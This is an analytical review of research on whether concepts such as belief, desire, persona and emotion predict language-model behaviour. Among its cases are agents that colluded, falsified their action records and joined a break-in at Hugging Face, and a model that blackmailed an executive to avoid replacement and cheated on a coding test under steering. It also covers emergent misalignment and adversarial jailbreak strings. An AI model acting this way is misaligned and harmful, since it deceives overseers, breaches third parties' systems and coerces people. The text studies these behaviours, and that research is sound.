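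Marks and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model worked out in its private reasoning that this was correct. In its reply, it first said the sum was incorrect, then said it was correct, and apologised for the confusion. The model has a strong tendency to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic, which explains the reply when no ordinary combination of beliefs and desires does.

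Certain strings of near-gibberish also make some models comply with harmful requests. Researchers find them by having a computer adjust the text until the model starts its reply in a compliant way. It is hard to think of a character whom such a string would persuade.

Marks and colleagues reply, as they do about miscounted letters, that the model is trying to portray a humanlike Assistant and doing it badly. With 3 + 5, the model can't have lacked the ability, since its private reasoning got the answer. They suggest instead that it has two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one as someone who knows arithmetic and the other as someone who says "no" to such questions, perhaps suspecting a trick. They compare the gibberish to getting the author of a story drunk.

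This may all be true, but with so many explanations available, it is hard to think of a mistake that would count against the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues do describe one kind. In their comparison, a character in a novel gets the boiling point of water wrong, and the author might be using the digits to send readers a coded message. The error would then have nothing to do with portraying the character. If a model's mistakes served a similarly unrelated purpose, they would be evidence against the persona selection model. The view can therefore be refuted in principle, but not by ordinary mistakes, however odd they are.

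Requiring independent evidence of the supposed fault would make the reply easier to test. If a model can't count the letters in a word, then a teacher in a story it writes should miscount them too. If the teacher counts correctly while the Assistant keeps getting it wrong, lack of ability doesn't explain the mistake. Mistakes due to limited ability should also become rarer as models improve. Smolin and Wilder found something like this in their strongest models, where the differences between equivalent ways of stating a decision had largely disappeared.

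The conflicting-directions explanation is harder to test. It predicts that the contradiction should go away if the user leaves out the yes-or-no question and asks only for the sum of 3 and 5. But a simple tendency to answer "no" would lead to the same prediction. Until the two explanations make different predictions, the psychological one adds nothing here.

### Explaining a break-in by motives

People also use intuitive psychology to explain what AI systems have done outside experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two of the researchers were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,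 2026) describes their findings.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and about 1,200 agents found an unauthorized way to communicate. Within hours, some had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on schemes to disguise where the answers came from, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

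This behavior makes sense only if the agents held a false belief. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would review the record of their actions and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check. Anyone who assumed that the agents would do whatever actually earned the highest score would have expected them to submit the answers at once. As with Maxi and his chocolate, predicting what they did requires knowing what they believed, even though the belief was false.

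Wijk and colleagues also explain why so many agents took part in the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. The agents thought it would help the group find a way to cheat, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. A forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, includes the reasoning of one agent that judged another's activity malicious and decided to stay out.

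Perhaps the agents' behavior can be explained without a wish to help. A reader of a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence about the incident suggests that each agent was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful for that. Some evidence goes against this. Several agents set up experiments that could spoil their own submissions and whose results would reach the other agents only after the ones that set them up had shut down. One noted that the results would be of no use to it but would help the shared pool, and went ahead.

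However, many volunteers had little time left or thought their own run was already spoiled, so they gave up little by helping. Another agent estimated the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent and called off its experiment. To separate the two explanations, researchers could observe whether agents with good prospects give them up when their peers ask.

The agents behaved quite unlike human cheats in one respect. They went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions but didn't try to change their written reasoning, where they discussed the plan openly. A scorer with the full record would have seen both the actions and the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents did this, but suggest that because OpenAI tries not to train on models' written reasoning, the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it. That explanation depends on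 how the agents were trained, and nobody could have reached it by imagining themselves in the agents' place.

The case has a clear weakness as a test of intuitive psychology, because Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning and used them to explain events that had already happened. They also had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, and had to leave much of that work to AI systems that they say are often unreliable. But their explanation does make predictions. If agents in a new run learned that nobody would check how they got their answers, they should submit them immediately and leave the record alone. If they learned that the scorer would also read their reasoning, they should start to hide that too.

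| Concept | Where it predicts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief | Capable models' decisions about a yes-or-no unknown, even in new subjects and under newly worded terms (Smolin and Wilder) | Weaker models, which treat equivalent terms differently |
| False belief | Agents' efforts to evade a check that did not exist (Wijk and colleagues, after the event) | The same agents' lack of interest in hiding their written reasoning |
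| Desire to help others | Agents' willingness to run experiments that benefited only their peers | Not yet separable from pursuit of their own task where helping cost little |
| Susceptibility to persuasion | The direction of the effect for all seven principles in three models (Meincke and colleagues) | How often a model complies, which varies widely with the phrasing |
| Character, as the model describes it | Other self-descriptions, which fit together much as people's do (Han and colleagues) | Conduct in most models, even after instructions to adopt a trait |
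| Knowledge and skill | Cases where ability at one task goes with ability at similar ones, as in people | 9.11 and 9.9, counting letters, and the contradictory reply about 3 + 5 (Marks and colleagues) |

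## What causes the fit between human concepts and model behaviour

Smolin and Wilder's successful predictions show that the fit between human concepts and language models comes at least partly from something about the models, and not only from observers' readiness to see minds. There are three main candidates for what causes it.

The fit between human concepts and model behaviour has three possible causes. The first is human text, from which models may have learned to think and act as people do. The second is post-training, in which developers reward conduct that people can follow and trust. The third is convergence, in which any capable learner facing the same world or task reaches similar states because the task requires them.

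Biologists call a likeness homology if it comes from a common source and analogy if it arose independently. A model's beliefs resemble ours by homology if the cause is human text, and by analogy, as an octopus's eye resembles ours, if the cause is convergence. Marks and colleagues compare the personas in a base model to the forelimb bones that bats, whales and people inherited from one ancestor, and post-training to the evolution that adapted those bones for flying, swimming and grasping.

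The causes predict different things when researchers change one part of a model's training.

| Cause | If the text changes | If the post-training changes | If the task changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Psychology changes with it, and human concepts fail for a system that read none | Little changes unless the training is very heavy | Concepts fail in situations that nobody has written about |
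| Post-training | Little changes | The fit grows or shrinks with what developers reward | Concepts fail outside the situations that training covered |
| Convergence | Little changes if the text describes the same world | Little changes | The learner has whatever concepts the new task requires, whether or not people have them |

All three causes could contribute, in different proportions for different concepts. For example, convergence might explain why the concept of belief applies to a model, while training on human text might explain why the concept of panic does.

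### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of human text as a cause in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of text. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed the roughly 9 per cent of pre-training data that discussed AI or described sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents, including news articles, film plots and textbook chapters, in which AI systems faced hard choices and behaved badly in one set and well in the other.

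Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The invented documents covered some of these scenarios but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

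| What the model read | Scenarios the documents covered (%) | Other scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text without AI | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text and badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text and well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect, which was just as strong on scenarios they didn't cover. The bad examples had no effect on uncovered scenarios. Results on uncovered scenarios matter because each covered scenario had thousands of documents about it, so a model could have memorised the answers. Choosing at random would produce the bad option half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 per cent are not evidence that a model seeks power.

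Convergence can't explain these differences, because all four models had the same training task and were trained on text about the same world. Post-training can't either, because the models hadn't had any yet. When the researchers later gave all four the same post-training, part of the effect remained. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to remove in post-training when a model has been trained on many examples of it.

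The experiment shows that text shapes the Assistant's character, but this text was about AIs, and other language models wrote the invented part of it. The models learned to make the choices that AIs made in the text they were trained on. This supports a broad version of the inheritance view, in which a model may take on a psychology that people imagined for a machine.

The effect of training text depends on more than its content. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the tendencies behind emergent misalignment to web documents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Further training on those stories did not reliably make models misbehave, but training on instructions and replies made from the same content did. This makes sense if training works as evidence about the Assistant, because a villainous reply to a user suggests that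 the Assistant is a villain, which a story about villains does not. The paper leaves open another explanation, that the difference came from the model-generated wording of the instructions and replies.

### Models from other times and places

Removing stories about AI from the training text leaves nearly all of human psychology in it, so researchers can change more by choosing whose writing a model learns from. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design trained on web text. Nearly all other language models have learned from the web, directly or through the output of other models, so some of what researchers believe about language models in general may be true only of models that learned from the web.

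The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. The 1930 model showed less knowledge and did worse overall, but about half of the overall gap disappeared when the researchers left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Some abilities seem to depend little on whose text a model is trained on. Levine and colleagues did not test the most important question here, whether attributing beliefs and desires to the two models predicts their behaviour equally well.

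Post-training complicates such comparisons. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing to turn their model into a conversation partner, but they also had a Claude model judge its replies. After this training, a smaller version of the model answered in lists, like a modern assistant. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care to exclude modern influence in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained their model on text from 1700 to 1913, and in post-training, every reply used only words from a passage of that period, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". A model like this could show how much of an assistant's familiar manner comes from modern post-training.

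A model trained only on text up to 1913 would not necessarily talk like a person from 1913. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, cites the historian Benjamin Breen's finding that training on nineteenth-century text doesn't guarantee a coherent point of view from that period. This is less surprising if a base model contains many personas. The writers of any period disagreed with one another, so something still has to select among the personas learned from their text.

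*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) had 240 people guess whether the 1930 model, or GPT-5.5, would call various situations good, bad or neither. The experiment was meant to change people's opinion of the past, and those who encountered the 1930 model became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. Comparing the guesses with the models' answers could also test how well human concepts fit model behaviour. If a model's values come from its training text, people today should misjudge the 1930 model mainly where moral opinion has changed since 1930. The comparison would need to control for capability, since GPT-5.5 is far more capable than the 1930 model.

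Human populations differ across places as well as times, and the web represents some much better than others. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers on psychological measures with data from many countries. *Exploring the Frontiers of LLMs in Psychological Applications*, a 2024 review, reports that the answers were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The less WEIRD a population was, the less GPT's answers resembled its own, with a correlation of −0.70. Convergence on what any mind must be like would not by itself explain why models resemble Americans more than Pakistanis.

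*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) found a similar tilt in the values of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a weaker one in BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, and in Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. We would expect this pattern if the training text caused the tilt. But these models also had different post-training, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) warns that a model trained on human feedback does not necessarily represent the average of its text. The people who gave the feedback might have made GPT more WEIRD. The same review also describes contrary evidence from Jin and colleagues, who found that GPT leaned towards holistic thinking, a style associated with East Asia, and showed no cultural bias in its value judgements. All these models are old, and comparing base models with their post-trained versions country by country would be more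 informative than another test of finished assistants.

### What text teaches about other minds

Before a model can take on human psychology from text, it has to learn that psychology, and Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured how far text alone takes it. They used stories much like that of Maxi and his chocolate. John puts a book in a box, and somebody moves it to a basket, either while John is there or while he is away. The story ends "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers calculate

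$$\log P(\text{box}) - \log P(\text{basket})$$

from the model's probabilities for the next word. The result should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it.

Of 41 openly available models, 14 gave reliably different odds depending on what John had seen. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average model 56.4 per cent, compared with about 82.7 per cent for human participants and 50 per cent for guessing. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points in accuracy. Training to follow instructions made no significant difference, so post-training does not seem to be the source of this ability.

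A second result distinguishes between what people might learn from language and what they probably learn in some other way. When the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" instead of "John looks for", both people and models leaned more towards the box, as if "thinks" hinted that John was wrong. People often use the word that way, so a reader could learn this from word patterns alone. The size of this effect in people was near the middle of the range for the models. But what John had seen affected people's answers more than any model's, even though the models had read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. Trott and colleagues mention bodily experience, social interaction and innate abilities as possible reasons for this difference.

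The models in the study were small by current standards and did not include the leading commercial ones. GPT-5 has since matched or beaten people in the strategic games that Sohail and colleagues used, but its developer publishes too little about its training for anyone to attribute this to text. Trott and colleagues' results support the claim that text teaches models to track beliefs, at least partly.

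### Training minds to be readable

People are also products of training, which may be part of why they are easy to understand. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that intuitive psychology regulates behaviour as well as describing it. If a woman says a bridge is unsafe and then drives her children across it, her friends will demand an explanation. Children learn early that they should do what they said they would, want things for reasons they can give, and feel sorry when they have hurt somebody. Adults hold themselves to the same standards. Tadeusz Zawidzki calls the wider process "mindshaping", which includes imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms. He thinks people can read one another's minds so easily because they have first made those minds alike. On this account, a prediction about a friend often comes true because both people try to act as the other expects.

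Developers shape assistants in a similar way. They reward replies that answer the question, give reasons and stay in character, and some publish a description of the character they want, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Marks and colleagues see Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new type of character, which post-training then draws out. They think this is most needed for traits that human characters rarely have, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory or with being switched off. When users correctly predict Claude's behaviour from the constitution, this is partly because Anthropic trained Claude to match it.

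The comparison with people is limited because friends correct each other throughout their lives and learn to anticipate each other's complaints. A user's objection may change the rest of a conversation, but it doesn't by itself change the network's parameters. Another limit is that developers can reward only what the judge of a reply sees, which might explain why Han and colleagues found that post-trained models described coherent personalities but often didn't behave accordingly. If someone calls himself easy-going but quarrels with everyone, other people will soon point out the inconsistency. Training that scores self-descriptions and behaviour separately doesn't penalize such inconsistencies. If McGeer is right, scoring them together should bring them closer.

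Comparisons between base and post-trained models show how post-training changes model behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Olmo and Llama families on Psych-201, a large collection of human responses from psychological experiments. The post-trained models were consistently worse than the base models at predicting what the participants did, regardless of model size or post-training method.

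*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested models with an eighteen-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. A base model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just below it on "enticing". Its post-trained version rated the world significantly less favourably, and fell below the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive". As a group, eight assistants from six companies scored below the human average on all four scales, though Claude Opus 5 came close to it on three.

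Post-training has a particularly clear effect on models' statements about their own minds. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted phrases in training data. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a pre-training collection of 383 billion tokens, but is very common in post-training data. In the Pile, "I don't have time" is 96 times as frequent as "I don't have feelings". So an assistant that denies having feelings probably did not learn to do so from human conversation. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) reports that safety training makes models attribute less of a mind to themselves and to other non-human things. Undoing this effect also moved their answers to a general social survey closer to those of the human population.

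These studies measure how closely models resemble people, which is different from how well human concepts fit them. A base model that answers first as a cheerful nurse and then as a gloomy novelist may match the human population very well, but it shows no lasting beliefs that would help predict its next answer. Post-training makes a model answer mostly as one character, and Han and colleagues found that post-trained models' answers to personality questionnaires varied less. One person with unusual but steady opinions is easier to predict than a group of ordinary people who disagree. Post-training can therefore make a model less like people but easier to understand using human concepts.

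Post-training can also give a model preferences. Marks and colleagues wrote an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a simple problem about dice, and tails meant a program to work out how best to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across fifty such messages it leaned towards the tasks it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side of the coin about equal odds. Text may have taught the base model what poisoning is and why people condemn it, but the preference appeared only after post-training. It also appeared when the model was writing as the user, which is hard to explain if only the Assistant character has preferences.

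### Learners that reach the same concepts

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Pictures and text record the same world, so models that get better at predicting either should arrive at the same statistical description of it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains. If brains share this description, larger and better models should also resemble them more closely.

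To test the hypothesis, researchers can take *n* photographs with captions and give the photographs to a vision model, A, and the captions to a language model, B. For each photograph *i* they find the *k* others that A represents most similarly, *N<sub>A</sub>(i)*, and do the same with the captions for B. The average overlap is

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

A vision model might place a beagle nearest to a terrier, a fox and a wolf, while a language model places it nearest to a terrier, a fox and a cat. The models share two of the three neighbours, so their overlap for the beagle is two thirds. Two unrelated models would overlap by about *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours compared and *n* is the total number of items.

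Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity scores can rise because of the models' size and the way researchers combine scores from many layers, even if the models have nothing in common. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data. Most of the upward trend then disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but it remained for measures of nearest neighbours, like the one above. This means larger models increasingly agree on which items are near each other, such as terriers and beagles, but not on how near they are.

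*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random parameters were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 on one common measure of overall similarity, against 0.612 after training. Much of the similarity thus came from the models' shared design. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in how the models process their input and didn't extend to how they reason from it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests reading the hypothesis more modestly, as a claim that models may come to share a description of whatever produced their data.

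People produced most of the data used to train vision and language models. They chose what to photograph and what to mention in the caption, so a vision model and a language model could agree because both learned from human choices. Even if they agree because of the world itself, that agreement would only concern what beliefs are about, since two models can both represent beagles as similar to terriers without either wanting anything.

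AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a cleaner case because it learned entirely by playing against itself, without human games. In a 2022 study, Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether simple statistical models could detect human chess concepts, such as king safety or an advantage in pieces, in the network's internal activity at different points in its training. Many of the concepts became detectable as AlphaZero improved, and the relative values it gave the pieces came close to those that chess teachers use. But AlphaZero tried a wide variety of first moves before settling on fewer, whereas recorded human play began with a narrow range of openings that later widened.

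If the task determines the concepts, a stronger player might also have some that people lack. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for these in AlphaZero. They searched its internal activity for patterns that separated its better plans from worse ones, and kept those that were largely absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the patterns and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better on new positions of the same kinds. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people lack some chess concepts and can learn some of the missing ones.

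Human text and post-training cannot explain AlphaZero's concepts. But those concepts are about chess, and to explain its play we seem to need only a wish to win and something like beliefs about the board. Convergence seems a good explanation of why the concepts of belief and goal apply to capable systems in general, but not of why an assistant writes as if it were in despair when it fails at a task.

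### Whether heavier reinforcement learning weakens the fit

Developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they did when people first described models as simulators. Marks and colleagues expect even heavier post-training to give models more room to develop apart from personas. They think this could happen if developers train models for work that no human character could do, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. However, each new model's pre-training data includes text about earlier assistants, which gives the model a ready-made character to build on.

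They also did not find that the persona selection model became any worse at predicting assistants' behaviour in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They work closely with the models, but this is an informal impression and they have their own account to defend. They think it plausible that the account will stay as useful as it is now, and also that it will become much less useful.

One experiment suggests that what a model has read can still influence the effects of reinforcement. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which models learned through reinforcement to cheat at their training tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. The broader misalignment disappeared when the models had also read documents that separated such cheating from bad character, so the text determined what the cheating implied about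 the models' character.

The fit might be expected to fail first in a model's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer, so the reasoning could drift into language that helps the model but that readers can't understand. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account predicts this. The reasoning should stay readable if the model treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but nothing keeps it readable if the model treats it as a tool for working out what the Assistant will say. Signs of drift appeared in 2025, when Bronson Schoen and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in its reasoning in ways that didn't fit their ordinary meanings.

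When Wijk and colleagues investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, they could still follow the agents' reasoning, so at least in that case it had not become a private language. The agents did differ from people in their attitude to being read, since they disguised their actions but not their reasoning. This was a single investigation, so it can't establish a trend.

Reinforcement may make some human concepts fit models better and others worse. A system that acts on one consistent estimate of a risk will usually do better than one whose estimate changes with the wording, so rewarding results should make the concept of belief fit more closely. Smolin and Wilder's results agree with this, since the most capable models, which have generally had a lot of reinforcement, fitted best. Panic, by contrast, made Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon worse. If the panic came from human text, heavy training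 on games should remove it. The concepts of belief and desire might then still predict how future models behave after much of their humanlike emotion has gone.

### Results that fit more than one cause

Only a few of these results point to a single cause. Human text is the only plausible explanation for the differences among Tice and colleagues' base models, and convergence is the only plausible explanation for AlphaZero's human chess concepts. Post-training must have contributed to Claude's leaning towards heads, because the base model did not have it.

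Language models' resemblance to WEIRD populations could come from the training text or from the people who gave feedback. The agreement between vision and language models could come from convergence, from the models' design or from the human choices behind both sets of data. The effects of text and convergence are hard to separate whenever a model is predicting people. Trott and colleagues' models learned about belief from text, but they might have done so because tracking what people know is the best way to predict what they do. If so, a learner that watched silent films would reach the same concept.

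Consistent degrees of belief are the best-tested case of fit, but their cause is the hardest to identify. People mostly act on what they think, so a model could have learned to do so from their writing. Post-training also rewards correct and consistent answers, and any system that decides under uncertainty benefits from a stable estimate. Running Smolin and Wilder's test on the 1930 model and its modern twin would show whether modern text matters, provided that both are capable enough to take it. Testing the last explanation, convergence, would require a system that had never read anything. This could perhaps be a network that learned by reinforcement to screen simulated patients and to accept or decline bets on them, with some combinations of patient and bet held back from training. If a single number for each patient also predicted the network's choices in the held-back combinations, human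 writing could not be the reason for its consistency.

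## Whether models that behave like people work like people inside

A model that learned from human writing might have learned only how people behave, or also some of what makes them behave that way. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network. They may find a concept of anger, meaning a pattern of activity that appears whenever somebody in a text is angry. They may also find that this pattern makes the Assistant answer as an angry person would. Or they may find a state like human anger, which lasts for a while, belongs to one person, and comes with a racing heart and a feeling.

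Evidence that a model has a concept of a mental state such as anger, or that the concept affects its behaviour, is not yet evidence that the model is in that state. A novelist's concept of anger helps determine what an angry character says, even if the novelist is calm.

### How researchers find a direction and test it

The numbers that a model's layers compute for each token are called activations. There are thousands of them, but suppose for simplicity that there are only two, and that they average (5, 6) over angry texts and (2, 2) over calm ones. The difference, (3, 4), is a direction that leads from calm to anger. In general, if *h* is the list of activations,

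$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{angry}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{calm})$$

Researchers can then score a new text by how far its activations lie along this direction. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the score is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. The average calm text scores 2.8 and the average angry one 7.8. A text with activations (4, 2) scores 4.0, which is closer to the calm average.

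As with Othello-GPT, researchers then have to alter the activations to learn whether the model uses this information. They add or subtract a multiple of the direction while the model is writing, which they call steering. If adding it makes the replies angrier, the direction can cause angry replies, but adding enough of it might make a network do things it would never do otherwise. Subtracting it gives better evidence about normal behaviour, because if ordinary angry replies become calmer, the direction was probably already helping to cause them.

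This method finds only the concepts researchers thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a very large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions features, and work out what each one stands for from the texts that activate it most.

### Evil, sycophancy and the toxic persona

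Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Researchers give a program the name and description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The program writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and the persona vector is the difference in the model's activations between the two sets of replies. In two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. The evil vector also became active before the models began an evil reply, so it could be used to predict one.

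Training can shift a model along the same directions. Models that learned from wrong answers to maths problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more inclined to invent facts. Subtracting the vectors afterwards reversed these changes but made the models less capable. Adding the vectors during training worked better, because the models could then fit the bad examples without changing their own character.

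These results show that a concept inside the model affects its behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that the evil vector can be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. The same features are active on pre-training texts that contain examples of these things, which suggests that the concept came from human writing. But the experiments show only that the vector makes cruel replies more likely, not that the model wants somebody to suffer, as a cruel person does.

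In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study why training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it malicious in general. They trained versions of GPT-4o to give bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance. They compared these models' activations on 44 test questions with the original model's, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered with each of these features to find the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment.

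The strongest feature was one the researchers call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the badly trained models less malicious. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two airmen in the Second World War who laugh about firing at mansions on a mountainside. So the model seems to use the same concept when it reads about such people and when it behaves like them.

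Several of the other features concern sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic descriptions of what not to do. This makes sense if the training examples are evidence about a character, because someone who is joking might also give terrible advice. Strengthening the toxic persona made the model recommend breaking the law more often but didn't increase its factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature could produce errors.

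Other researchers have found similar features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that steering a single feature in four openly available models produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and could bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature that weakens in misaligned models. Strengthening it brought their misalignment score below 1 per cent.

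The toxic persona does not explain every case, however. Wang and colleagues found that it was not very active in models trained on bad examples written by people, though these models were also less clearly malicious and often incoherent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that the training damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and play each one consistently. It tests this by comparing models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values when they play different roles. If the ability has collapsed, a misaligned model should be worse at playing a saint and a villain differently, whereas a model that has only adopted a worse character as its default should still be able to play both.

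### The Assistant's place among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied where the Assistant lies among the characters a model can play. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the replies that fit the role, then found the directions along which the roles differed most. In every model, the main direction ran from fantastical or unconventional characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The Assistant, answering as itself, was near the professional end.

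The Assistant Axis is the difference between a model's average activations as the Assistant and its average activations across the other roles. When researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and when they steered it further, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to the god of the code.

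To test whether post-training had created the axis, Lu and colleagues took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. Steering made the base models more likely to continue "My job is to" as therapists or consultants, and less likely to mention a religious or spiritual purpose. The axis therefore already represented something similar before post-training. The main directions along which the roles differed were also nearly the same in Gemma's base and post-trained versions, though Lu and colleagues measured this on replies the post-trained model had written.

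They could use the axis to keep a model in character. If *v* is the axis and *τ* a typical score for the Assistant, they changed the activations by the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the score along the axis. With *v* scaled to length 1, a score of 4 and a *τ* of 5, the rule adds one unit of *v* and brings the score up to 5. If the score is already above 5, nothing changes. Applied across several layers in Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies to prompts that asked for a harmful character by nearly 60 per cent, without reducing performance on tests of ability.

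The axis thus represents a concept of a helpful professional that affects behavior, but a model's position on it is less stable than a person's character. Conversations about coding kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away. The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis, with an *R*² between 0.53 and 0.77. It predicted the change from the previous reply much less well, with an *R*² of 0.10. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message, and less on its previous position. People also behave differently in different company, but we expect their character to change less when the subject changes.

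### Emotions and what they do

Researchers have tested models for emotion concepts, the effects of those concepts and, to some extent, emotional states. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions.

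The resulting directions respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, the direction for "terrified" became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The directions are also arranged much as people arrange emotions. One dimension correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81), and another with their ratings of how intense it is (r = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because they think a simple model of word meanings might show a similar arrangement.

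More strikingly, the directions change what the model does. In one test, an AI assistant named Alex learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible without cheating, which it can do by exploiting a pattern in the test lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or cheated when the researchers changed its activations by 5 per cent of their typical size.

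| Change to the activations | Blackmail (%) | Cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| More desperation | 72 | 100 |
| Less desperation | 0 | 0 |
| More calm | 0 | 0 |
| Less calm | 66 | 100 |

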